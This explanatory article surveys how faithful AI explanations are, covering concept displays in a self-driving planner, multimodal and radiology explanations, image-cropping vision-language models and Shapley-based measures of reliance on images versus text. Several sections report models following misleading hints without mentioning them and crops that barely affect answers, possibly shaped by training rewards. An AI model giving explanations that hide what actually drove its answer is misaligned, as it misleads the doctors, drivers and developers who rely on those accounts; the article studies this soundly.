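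In one test, the car stopped beside parked cars. For this test, Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the concept classifier $C$ ran alongside the original reward layer $R$ instead of feeding a new one. The concept scores had no influence on the car, so the display gave an ordinary post-hoc explanation. Both layers read the same encoding $z$, so they plausibly responded to the same things, but $R$ could have reacted to something that none of $C$'s concepts covered. The test is useful evidence about how drivers respond to a concept display, but it does not show whether forcing decisions through concepts has a benefit.

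In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's belief because it changed the road and not just the display. It is weaker evidence for the alternative explanation, because the car could have stopped for some other feature of the location, for which "approaching stopped vehicle" was the nearest available label. A more direct check is to set that concept's score to zero in a recording of the scene and recompute the rewards. If driving on then has the highest reward, the score was necessary for the stop. Finding out what raised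 the score would require further changes to the scene.

The cyclist test is the most important of the three. The car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the driver concluded that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low. The driver became more cautious, and the researchers then investigated.

The perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup system braked each time. Without the display, the driver would have had good reason to trust the planner more after every successful stop.

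The low score alone did not prove any of this, because the classifier might have failed to recognise a cyclist whom the planner did take into account. The display gave the driver a reason for caution, and the later analysis established the cause. Developers use explanations in this way, confirming each finding by other means. It worked here because the driver knew a cyclist was there and could notice the mismatch.

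### A readable concept can still be wrong

In the preprint, the classifier recognised concepts with an average accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. The Rundown mentions that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also contain classification errors. MIT News, by contrast, writes that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no figures.

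If a single concept had exactly the preprint's average accuracy, precision and recall, it would be present in about 164 of every 1,000 moments. The classifier would detect it in 126 of those moments and miss it in 38. It would also report the concept in about 422 moments when it was absent, so more than three out of four reports a driver saw would be false alarms. A display that never reported the concept would be right 84% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness here.

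Some concepts are presumably much better than this average, and the driver also saw probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. Still, these figures are far too low for anyone to treat a reported concept as a fact about the road.

A planner can drive almost as well as before even though its only inputs are so often wrong. This may be because many errors don't change which trajectory it chooses. For example, a false "close to cyclist" has no effect if it lowers every candidate's reward equally. The exact scores may also leak information beyond the concepts they are named after. The car would then still act on its concept scores, but a driver who read "approaching stopped vehicle" would misunderstand how the planner used that score.

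A display of concept scores also leaves out the weights in $R'$. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, show why this matters for a different planner, GTRS. They used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in its activations, then calculated how much each concept contributed to the score of the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a concept for the yellow road markings found at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight ahead. Someone who saw only the activation might have expected the car to turn left.

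### Causes that are only correlations

GTRS has separate outputs for different aspects of good driving, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard traced the influence of several "car ahead" concepts on these outputs. The concepts influenced the collision scores much more strongly when a trajectory was likely to end in a collision, as they should. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. According to the researchers, the planner had learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a junction or a red light, because they often occur together.

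This fault differs from a phantom vehicle. The concept correctly identifies a real car ahead and affects the output, but it is a poor basis for judging traffic lights, so the planner might misjudge a red light on an empty road. A display showing "car ahead" would be correct but would not reveal the problem, because the driver would assume the concept mattered for avoiding a collision.

Motzkus and Bernhard report that they could improve driving scores without retraining by switching off concepts linked to errors. They worked with recorded scenes and a benchmark. Inserting the autoencoder also affected driving. Among their TopK autoencoders, one with 256 concepts reproduced the planner's activations best, explaining 99.5% of the variance, and had a driving score of 0.497. Another with 1,024 concepts explained 99.2% and scored 0.552. The closer reproduction had the lower driving score, which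 is a reason to measure the driving itself, as the CW-Net team did.

Another way to check a concept is to change only the road scene. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change, for example, the state of a traffic light or whether a stop sign was present, while keeping the route instruction and the car's past motion the same. Some of the concepts they had found with a sparse autoencoder responded systematically to these edits. When the researchers increased or decreased individual concepts directly, the planned steering and braking changed in a predictable direction.

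The same study shows why such checks are necessary. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different route instructions and past motions and measured what made the concepts vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route instruction and past motion. In a planner like this, a concept that seems to represent a stopped vehicle may partly reflect the car's own slowing. Edited images can expose the confusion, although an edit may also change unintended details. The study used recorded driving, so it doesn't show how a car would behave on the road after such an intervention.

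### Explaining the planner is not explaining the car

In the cyclist test, the perception software and the backup brake worked, but the planner did not. The planner ignored the cyclist, and the car braked because the backup brake overrode the planner. CW-Net could help explain only the planner's decision, not the car's braking, because the backup brake did not use CW-Net's concepts.

This division is normal when developers test experimental planners. To put CW-Net on the car, the team used a wrapper that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lab2Car*. The wrapper treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch. It derives limits from the sketch, the map and the predicted movements of other road users, then calculates a safe and comfortable trajectory within those limits for the car to follow.

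Heim and colleagues measured how much the wrapper changes results with other planners. In 1,602 simulated scenarios, a planner called Urban Driver averaged 0.057 front collisions per scenario when the car followed the planner's sketch without regard to obstacles. With the full set of limits, the average fell to 0.008, and the distance travelled fell from 215 to 136 metres. On a private track, the safety driver had to intervene twice when the wrapper ignored other vehicles. Simulations of those scenes confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have caused a collision. With limits for other vehicles, nobody had to intervene for safety.

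An explanation can therefore be faithful to such a planner without explaining the car's movement. The planner's concepts may support driving on while the wrapper slows the car down. Published accounts of the cyclist test attribute the stop to emergency braking and do not name Lab2Car, but in either case the planner's concepts may not explain the stop to the driver. To explain why the car stopped, a display would also have to show which component determined the final command. It could then show "emergency brake, planner overruled", which is probably more urgent for the driver than any single concept.

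Gaps can also occur before the planner. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's input from a planner called iPad, its concepts did not change. The planner had not learned to use the camera. An assessor who knew only that the car had a rear camera, or that its perception software could detect cyclists, might wrongly assume that the planner used this information.

### Whether the display helps people

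In the preprint's online study of 120 people, average agreement with a mistaken belief about the car was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is considerable, but it shows only that the explanations led people to give up a wrong belief. People who accepted whatever the display showed would have done equally well, because the display was more accurate than the belief in this study.

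The *Nature* version includes studies of prediction, which are more demanding because people's answers can be checked against the car's next movement. The Rundown describes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and a separate study of situational awareness with 99 participants. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is fairer than a comparison with no information, since any additional display might make people pay more attention. Explanations improved predictions, including those of surprising events in the larger study.

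The larger study used the public-road recordings, in which a person was driving, so the concepts did not cause the car's movements. Their faithfulness to the planner therefore cannot explain the benefit. The result suggests that a short description of the traffic helps people anticipate what a car will do. The track tests are more relevant evidence about how well people understand the planner's own mistakes, but they covered only a few situations.

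The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. That planner was an early experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so it was useful for finding faults but is a poor guide to how often a more mature planner would produce them. The test drivers were experienced safety drivers, whose job is to watch for errors, and even they needed time to interpret the probabilities. The researchers also warn that a display in an ordinary car must not distract the driver. Nobody has yet shown that the display would let a driver intervene early enough to prevent a crash.

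## Explanations that pair words with image regions

When CW-Net displayed "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car was next to a traffic cone, the driver learned what the planner had supposedly detected but not where. A heatmap highlights a location without naming what was detected there. Some multi-modal explanations therefore pair a sentence with a marked image region.

Written explanations and marked image regions can also each help where the other is weak. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that explains its answers about photographs in both ways. When the question was whether a man was leaning forward, the written explanation was only that he was riding a wave, but the marked region made his posture easy to see. When the question was whether it was cloudy, the marked region covered patches of sky, which would suit either answer, but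 the written explanation, that the sky was clear blue, supported only one.

### An answer, a region and a sentence

The model, called PJ-X, works in four steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, with a list of numbers for each cell. A language network turns the question into another list.
2. PJ-X combines these lists and gives each cell a weight. The weights form an attention map. From the weighted sum of the cells and the question, it chooses one of 3,000 answers.
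3. It combines the image, the question and the chosen answer, and computes a second attention map. This is the region that the user sees.
4. From the weighted sum of the cells in the second map, the question and the answer, another language network writes a sentence one word at a time.

In both maps, the weight of the cell in row $n$ and column $m$ comes from a score $a_{n,m}$:

$$\alpha_{n,m} = \frac{e^{a_{n,m}}}{\sum_{i,j} e^{a_{i,j}}} .$$

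The weights add up to 1. If there were only two cells, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the weighted sum would consist mostly of the first cell.

To train the sentence writer, the researchers collected two datasets of people justifying an answer. VQA-X has 28,180 photographs with questions, answers and 41,817 written explanations. It leaves out trivial questions, such as the colour of a banana. Many questions come in pairs that ask the same thing about two similar photographs with different answers, which would expose a model that had memorised one reason per question. ACT-X has 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, with three explanations each. Annotators had to explain how they could tell what the person was doing, in at least ten words and without naming the activity.

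For some of the photographs, people also outlined the region that best justified the answer. The researchers used these outlines only for testing. PJ-X learned indirectly where to point, because a well-chosen region made it easier to reproduce the human-written sentence.

### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

In one experiment, participants saw a photograph, the question, the correct answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's answer. They had to judge whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. Their accuracy was:

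| Explanation | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Model trained on ordinary image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Model without the explanation map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full model | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full model did best on both datasets. Its lead over the version without a map comes partly from better sentences, not only from seeing a region, because that version also generated its sentences without the map. Judges rated 38% of the full model's ACT-X sentences as at least equal to human ones, compared with 21% for the version without a map.

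A more serious limitation is that the participants knew the correct answer. If the photograph shows someone mowing a lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, a participant can infer that the model answered "vacuuming" without learning why. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations reveal the model's answer, but not that they reveal its reasons. A dermatologist using a classifier, by contrast, already sees the model's diagnosis and does not know whether it is correct.

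### Two maps for one answer

Park and colleagues also compared both attention maps with the regions that people had outlined, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On VQA-X, the correlation was 0.22 for the map behind the answer and 0.34 for the map behind the explanation. On ACT-X, it was 0.01 and 0.39.

The researchers present this as an improvement because the explanation map is closer to where people would point. But it also casts doubt on the map's faithfulness. On ACT-X, the map that PJ-X used to choose the activity had almost nothing in common with human judgement, yet the user saw a different map that looked much more sensible.

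*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, discusses this problem and distinguishes introspective explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, from justifications, which give the evidence a person might cite. It classes the explanatory sentences as justifications. It also displays both the answer map and the explanation map, so a user could at least notice a mismatch. In a photograph of a skier, for example, the answer map covers the skis and legs, while the explanation map points to other evidence.

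Training on human explanations teaches a model to write plausible explanations, not to report how it reached its decision. If a model recognised mowing from the grass alone, it would still learn to mention the man pushing a machine, because the human explanation in the dataset does.

Later projects extended the approach but kept this weakness. In BDD-X, a dataset of driving videos, annotators described what a car did and why. The annotators were not the drivers, so even the reasons in the training data are observers' guesses. The e-ViL benchmark compares models that answer and explain, partly through human ratings of how well the explanation justifies the answer. NLX-GPT uses a single language model to write the answer and then the reason as one text. This removes the separate explanation network, but the reason comes after the answer and so cannot have influenced it.

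### Radiology reports with marked findings

A radiologist who receives an automatically generated report on a chest X-ray has to check each sentence against the image, and marked regions shorten the search. What can be proved from the regions depends on how the system produces them.

The simplest way to pair words with image regions is to add the regions after the report is written. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) presents MedGrounder, which splits a finished report into sentences and finds zero, one or more boxes in the image for each. It works with any report generator. But a box shows only where MedGrounder found something that fits the sentence, so it provides a separate check on the sentence but no evidence of what the generator relied on.

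*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) connects words and image regions more closely. Its system, CheXTR, predicts a set of findings, each with a name, a location among 187 anatomical regions, and attributes such as severity. It merges duplicates, then turns the list into a report using either a fixed template or a small language model. The template cannot mention an abnormality missing from the list, so an assessor can trace every reported abnormality to an entry, as in a concept bottleneck.

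This structure did not make the reports less accurate. With the template, CheXTR had an F1 score of 0.626 across 14 types of observation, compared with 0.592 for the best competing model, which has about 35 times as many parameters. On VinDr-CXR, an image collection from outside CheXTR's training data, its reports included 39% of the findings that radiologists had boxed, compared with 31% for MAIRA-2, which generates sentences and boxes together. When CheXTR's reports included a finding, its region contained the centre of the radiologist's box 96% of the time, compared with 87% for MAIRA-2.

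These regions are whole anatomical areas, though, and a large area easily contains the centre of a box. On a stricter score that combines naming a finding with how closely the region fits the box, CheXTR reached 0.126 out of 1 and MAIRA-2 reached 0.098. CheXTR also computes the name and the region in parallel from the same internal vector, and it learns the region mostly from the body part named in the radiologist's report. The model could therefore report a collapsed lung because the image shows a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition, and still mark the lung.

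*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, which surveys the whole X-ray, crops one anatomical region after another, interprets each crop in writing and then composes the report. A language model created the training examples by turning finished reports into 159,416 sequences of step-by-step reasoning, so ARIVE learned to imitate reasoning reconstructed from known conclusions. Further training rewarded it for choosing the right regions and for correct findings in both the reasoning and the report.

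In 100 cases, the reasoning fully supported 572 of the 597 claims that a language model extracted from the reports. A radiologist gave traceability top marks in 90% of the cases, but gave the location of the regions top marks in only 50%. The radiologist found errors in 8 reports without the reasoning and in 11 with it, though the review with the reasoning took longer and was a second look at the same reports.

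Written reasoning alone did not improve the reports. On GREEN, a measure that weighs correct findings against clinically important errors, a model trained only on reports scored 0.335. Adding written reasoning lowered the score to 0.314, adding the crops brought it to 0.320, and adding the rewards raised it to 0.360. When the reward for correct findings in the report was removed, ARIVE's regions overlapped more with the correct ones, but its reports became less accurate.

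The reasoning must agree with the report for the explanation to be faithful, but the model could have based both texts on a first impression of the whole X-ray. A tester would have to change the crops to learn whether they influenced the report.

### Changing the region

Suppose a classifier marks black dots at the edge of a mole and writes "melanoma, because of black dots". A tester can paint over the dots and run the classifier again. If the diagnosis and the sentence both change, this is good evidence for the explanation, provided the painting changed nothing else that matters. If the diagnosis changes but the sentence still mentions dots, the sentence does not depend on the dots. If only the sentence changes, the diagnosis did not require the dots, perhaps because other signs were sufficient.

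This kind of test is easy to run on vision-language models that crop images while they reason. Such a model writes some reasoning, requests an enlarged part of the image, and continues after receiving the crop, so the tester can swap the crop without editing the original image.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops with parts of the photograph that barely overlapped them and left the written reasoning unchanged. Separately, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning and left the crops unchanged. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

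| Model | Wrong crops | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |

The effects of the wrong crops were small enough to be due to chance. The models still had the whole photograph, so they may have found the detail there. That would be a good reason for an answer to stay the same, but it would also mean that the answer did not depend on the crop.

Other models depend much more on their crops. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, replacing every crop with a random part of the same photograph. On V* Bench, DeepEyes again hardly changed, going from 83.3% to 83.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, and Mini-o3 from 87.8% to 23.6%. Accuracy fell partly because these models often detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting more until they reached the limit. When the researchers forced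 an answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal.

They also measured the effect of single crops. Before and after each crop, they calculated how far the model favoured the correct answer:

$$g = P(\text{correct answer}) - P(\text{most likely wrong answer}).$$

For DeepEyes, a real crop raised $g$ by 0.412 on average, and a random crop raised it by 0.359. Only the difference of 0.053 came from what the crop showed, so requesting a crop moved the model towards the correct answer almost regardless of which part of the photograph it received. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised $g$ by 0.200 and a random crop by 0.001, so nearly the whole effect came from the content.

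Wang and colleagues count a response as using crops effectively if the model was not already nearly certain, at least one crop contributed 0.01 or more, and the model stopped requesting crops in time. By this fairly lenient standard, 8% of DeepEyes' responses qualified, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's. Most of the others are in a group they call "Calling Without Looking". That name is too strong for some of these cases, because the measure counts only movement towards the correct answer. The group can therefore include responses in which a crop affected the answer by misleading the model.

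Whether a crop is evidence of what a model used or just decoration varies between models, and between questions for the same model, so a developer cannot assume either.

### Adding a misleading hint

An explanation can also omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint that favours a wrong answer, then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its explanation mentions it.

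Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models about the colours of polygons. The hint was a mark in the image, a written suggestion or both. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without hints:

| Misleading hint | Followed the hint | Followed it without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the image | 44 | 40 |
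| Mark and written suggestion | 49 | 6 |

Judged only by the hints it left unmentioned, the model became far more open when the researchers added the written suggestion, but it also gave more wrong answers. In 41 of the 49 errors, the explanation did not mention the mark in the image, usually because it named only the text. This fits a 2025 finding by Balasubramanian and colleagues, cited by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, that models report subtle hints in images less often than explicit hints in text.

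Prompting for visual evidence and a mention of any hints improved disclosure but did not reduce errors. In 40 polygon scenes, unmentioned hints fell from 6 to 0, while errors stayed at 39. On photographs with recoloured objects, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83% to 95%.

These models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, but the researchers also found both kinds of behaviour in commercial models. An OpenAI model followed the hint in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned it. A Google model followed it in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned it every time. The samples are too small to rank the companies' models, but they show that a model may mention a hint in its explanation and still answer wrongly. A test therefore has to record both whether the explanation mentions the hint and whether the answer is correct.

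Another experiment in the study affects how to interpret the large effect of wrong text that Liu and colleagues found. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints and gave it reasoning it had written without hints. It answered 30 correctly. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and 1 right when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The edited reasoning was often vague, so this does not prove that good visual reasoning is useless. But a model may change its answer after someone edits its reasoning simply because the text now suggests a different answer.

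*Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) proposes a test for medical models that edits a specific clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as the side, severity or presence of a finding, and checks whether the answer follows the edit. If a radiology model's conclusion depends on what it wrote, changing "fluid on the left" to "fluid on the right" should change the conclusion. An answer that follows the edit shows only that the text influences it, not that the original statement was true.

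### Training models to use what they mark

Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suspect that training rewards can lead models to ignore the image crops they make. Developers usually reward a model for a correct final answer, and sometimes for making a crop at all, so the model gets the same reward whether or not its response relied on the crop. Wang and colleagues call this a hypothesis, because nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models with different rewards to isolate the cause.

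*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provides some supporting evidence. They trained two models to crop and zoom, and tested them throughout training with the tool switched on and off. By their measure, at least 70% of the change in performance also appeared with the tool off. A bonus for cropping mainly changed how often the models cropped, and brought no lasting improvement on questions they could not answer without the tool. But when reviewers examined 187 answers that Qwen3-VL had corrected by cropping, they found that in 174 of them the crop matched what a person would have looked for.

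*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to address the problem without training. It separates statements about what is in the image from the inferences that follow. Another model checks each statement against the image, and the original model rewrites those that fail. This reduced the share of false statements about the image without lowering accuracy. Fewer such errors would help a radiologist, but a statement can be true of the image and still have played no part in the answer.

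Liu and colleagues change the training reward instead. Their method, SCCM, gives a model extra reward if a separate model can answer the question from the crops alone, and more if the crops are small:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra reward, and $r_s$ is 1 if the crops are sufficient and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_m$ is the average amount of cropped image data across several attempts at the same question, divided by the amount in this attempt. A sufficient crop that uses half the average amount therefore gets twice the usual bonus. Without $r_m$, the model learned to crop very large areas, sometimes the whole photograph.

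On V* Bench, the crops were sufficient for 76% of the responses after this training, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, the model it builds on. Swapping in wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, compared with 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. The drop was now statistically significant on V* Bench, but not in the overall results on either version of HR-Bench, a second set of large photographs. The reward depends on whether another model could use the crop, not on whether this model did. After training, the crops were much better evidence for a reader, but the model's own answers still depended on them only slightly.

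## Explaining models that take in several kinds of data

Suppose a hospital model reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's note and answers "pneumonia". A heatmap marks hazy areas in the lungs, and a separate method highlights the word "cough" in the note. A doctor who sees both will probably assume that the model combined the two sources. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives a similar case where this assumption is wrong, because the X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia and the model based its answer on the phrase "common cold" in the note.

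The displays cannot reveal this shortcut because each compares only the parts of one input. Software usually colors a heatmap's highest score red, however small that score is, so the reddest part of the X-ray may have had almost no effect on the diagnosis. To compare the effects of the X-ray and the note, a tester has to measure both on the same scale.

### Equal shares, different models

A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are the image $I$ and the text $T$, and the reward $v$ is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in brackets. A tester can add the image first or second, and its share is the average of its effects in the two orders:

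$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I,T) - v(T)\big].$$

The text's share follows by swapping $I$ and $T$. The interaction is the effect of having both inputs beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing).$$

Take four models that all raise the probability of pneumonia from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(I)$ | $v(T)$ | $v(I,T)$ | Image share | Text share | Interaction |
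|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Note only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The shares identify the model that ignores the X-ray but are the same for the other three. Without the X-ray, the output would fall to 0.7 in the additive model and 0.5 in the joint one, and stay at 0.9 in the third. Shares alone therefore do not show how a model combined its inputs.

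### How far models rely on text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat every piece of text and every image patch as a player. They add up the absolute Shapley values for each modality and report the text's part of the total:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

With 40 players there are about a trillion combinations of inputs, so they estimate the values from a random sample of 81.

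Earlier measures compared a model's accuracy with and without one modality, and they gave conflicting results on whether a model called LXMERT relied more on images or on text. Accuracy is a poor guide because if a model is wrong both with and without the image, its accuracy does not change, even if the image caused the first mistake. By the new measure, on a test of whether captions fit photographs, the text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of a model called ALBEF, so not all of these models relied more on text.

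Newer models that write their answers relied much more on text than earlier models did. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) found that text accounted for 85% to 97% of the input's influence on the answers when four such models were asked about photographs. When the models explained their answers, the text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower. An explanation may therefore draw on parts of the photograph that hardly affected the answer.

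A model can rely heavily on the photograph even when the text share is 90%. It needs the question to produce an answer, so the question matters even when the answer depends entirely on the image. Absolute values can also overstate the image's contribution. For example, two patches with values of 0.3 and −0.3 add 0.6 to the image's total, although together they leave the output unchanged.

The share credited to each kind of data also depends on whether it is calculated for the whole input or per frame and word. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated shares for video, question and answer options in six video models. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the video's share was 20% for InternVideo, which received 10 frames, and 30% for VideoLLaMA3, which received 180. When they compared the average effect of a single frame with that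 of a single word, the video's share was 51% for InternVideo and 14% for VideoLLaMA3, so a developer could describe either model as relying more on video, depending on the measure.

The test questions also affect the result. When Pollard and Wray hid the question but kept the video and answer options, LLaVA-Video's accuracy on EgoSchema rose from 72% to 76%. The difference is only two questions out of 50, but it suggests that the model could often pick the option that fitted the video without seeing the question. Hiding the video lowered accuracy to 46%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. Adding more wrong options increased the video's share, so a low share is partly due to an easy test.

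### Measuring the interaction

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, which reports the interaction between modalities as a percentage. It subtracts half of the interaction from each modality's share, then divides the size of the interaction by the total size of the interaction and the two adjusted shares. For the four pneumonia models, the result is 0% for the additive one, 100% for the joint one, 33% for the one that needs either input, and 0% for the one that uses only the note.

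Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data with known answers. In one dataset, the answer depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was 1, which neither input reveals alone. InterSHAP gave 99.7% for the exact rule and 98.0% for a trained network. When one input contained the whole answer, it gave 0% and 0.2% respectively. It gave 58% for a network trained on random data with nothing to learn, so a high percentage doesn't show that a model reasons well. InterSHAP is also less precise for single cases. For the network that scored 98.0% overall, the single-case scores averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

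In medical models, the interaction between inputs is usually small. Wenderoth and colleagues measured it at between 1.2% and 12.3% for models that predict diagnoses or deaths from intensive-care records. For a model that identifies blood cells from gene activity and proteins, it averaged below 2%, but for one rare type, with 97 of the 7,132 cells, it accounted for 0.45 of the 0.52 by which the inputs raised the predicted probability. A developer who looked only at the average might explain the two inputs separately and so explain the rare cases incorrectly.

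*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) examines four models that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. The least accurate model had the highest cross-modal interaction, at 4.8%, while the other three had between 3.0% and 4.5%. The formula printed in the paper gives interaction about half the weight it has in the original method, but these figures would be low even if doubled. The models seem to have benefited mainly from adding two separate signals together. The researchers note that the image and gene components were trained separately, which may have limited what the models could learn from the combination.

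This result narrows Agarwal's argument that developers should stop relying on separate explanations for models with several inputs. Swift and colleagues in effect argue that these explanations remain valid when a model is additive. Even then, the doctor needs to know how much each of the two inputs contributed, since a faithful heatmap of the X-ray does not show that the X-ray affected the prediction.

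Developers can try to increase the interaction between kinds of data. A training method called *InfMasking* (2026) raised the interaction's share of the models' behaviour from 0.25% to 8.9% on one benchmark and from 3.8% to 6.7% on another, so most of the behaviour still came from the separate effects of each kind of data.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction between each image patch and each word, which shows where the inputs interacted, as a percentage cannot. In one example, a model asked for the colour of a bottle's white top answered "orange", and the resulting map showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator. In another, a model correctly denied that two dogs were both white, and the white dog had negative interactions with the question, so a negative interaction is not necessarily a fault. These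 are selected examples, and they support the maps mainly by being plausible.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Shapley values divide up a model's output. Another approach, partial information decomposition, measures how inputs and answers vary together over many cases. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes it as

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S .$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the image $X_V$ and the text $X_L$ together provide about the answer $Y$. Redundant information $R$ is in both inputs, unique information is in only the image ($U_V$) or only the text ($U_L$), and synergistic information $S$ appears only when the inputs are combined.

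An example in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) can be adapted to an image and a text. The answer consists of three yes-or-no facts, each one bit of information. Only the image contains the first fact, so that bit is unique to the image. Both inputs contain the second, so that bit is redundant. The text records a random coin flip, and the image contains the third fact, reversed if the coin came up heads. The third bit is synergistic because it can be recovered only by combining the two inputs.

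In real data, researchers can measure the total information, the image's information ($R + U_V$) and the text's information ($R + U_L$). These three measurements cannot determine four unknowns, so they need another definition. A common one considers every distribution $Q$ of images, texts and answers that preserves how each input relates to the answer on its own. Synergy is the amount by which the real total exceeds the smallest possible total:

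$$S = I(X_V, X_L; Y) - \min_Q I_Q(X_V, X_L; Y).$$

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied this definition to 26 models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. It used each model's own predictions as $Y$, so the results describe the models and not the correct answers. Redundant information and information unique to the image were small throughout. A photograph without a question rarely determines an answer, so most of the image's influence has to appear as synergy. The small values therefore don't show that the models neglected images.

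On general questions and on a test of whether objects were present, synergy was high, and models with more of it tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.75). On medical questions, synergy was lower and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.43. The models depended more on information from the text there, including what they had learned about language in training. The InternVL and Qwen models consistently relied more on combining inputs, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on language.

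As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and measured how far accuracy fell. The correlation between this drop and synergy was 0.81 on the general questions but 0.40 on the medical ones. A high synergy score is therefore weaker evidence that a model needs the image when the question is medical. The scores also describe a whole dataset, so a doctor cannot use them to check whether the model used one patient's X-ray.

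### What it means to remove an input

All these measurements require the model's output without the X-ray. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to supply a substitute, and the choice of substitute slightly changes what is measured. A black image contains no evidence, but the model may never have seen one, so its output may be unpredictable. Another patient's X-ray resembles the images the model was trained on, but it contains evidence of its own, such as clear lungs.

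Swift and colleagues measured how much the substitute for a missing input affects the result. For one of their tumour models, tested on the same patients each time, the interaction was 3.0% when they replaced the missing input with the average over all patients, 3.5% when they used another patient's data, and 12.1% when they used zeros. MM-SHAP and MultiSHAP both replace image patches with zeros, so their results may include a similar distortion. Xiu and colleagues instead used random noise with the same average and spread as real inputs, though they acknowledge that this only approximates a missing input.

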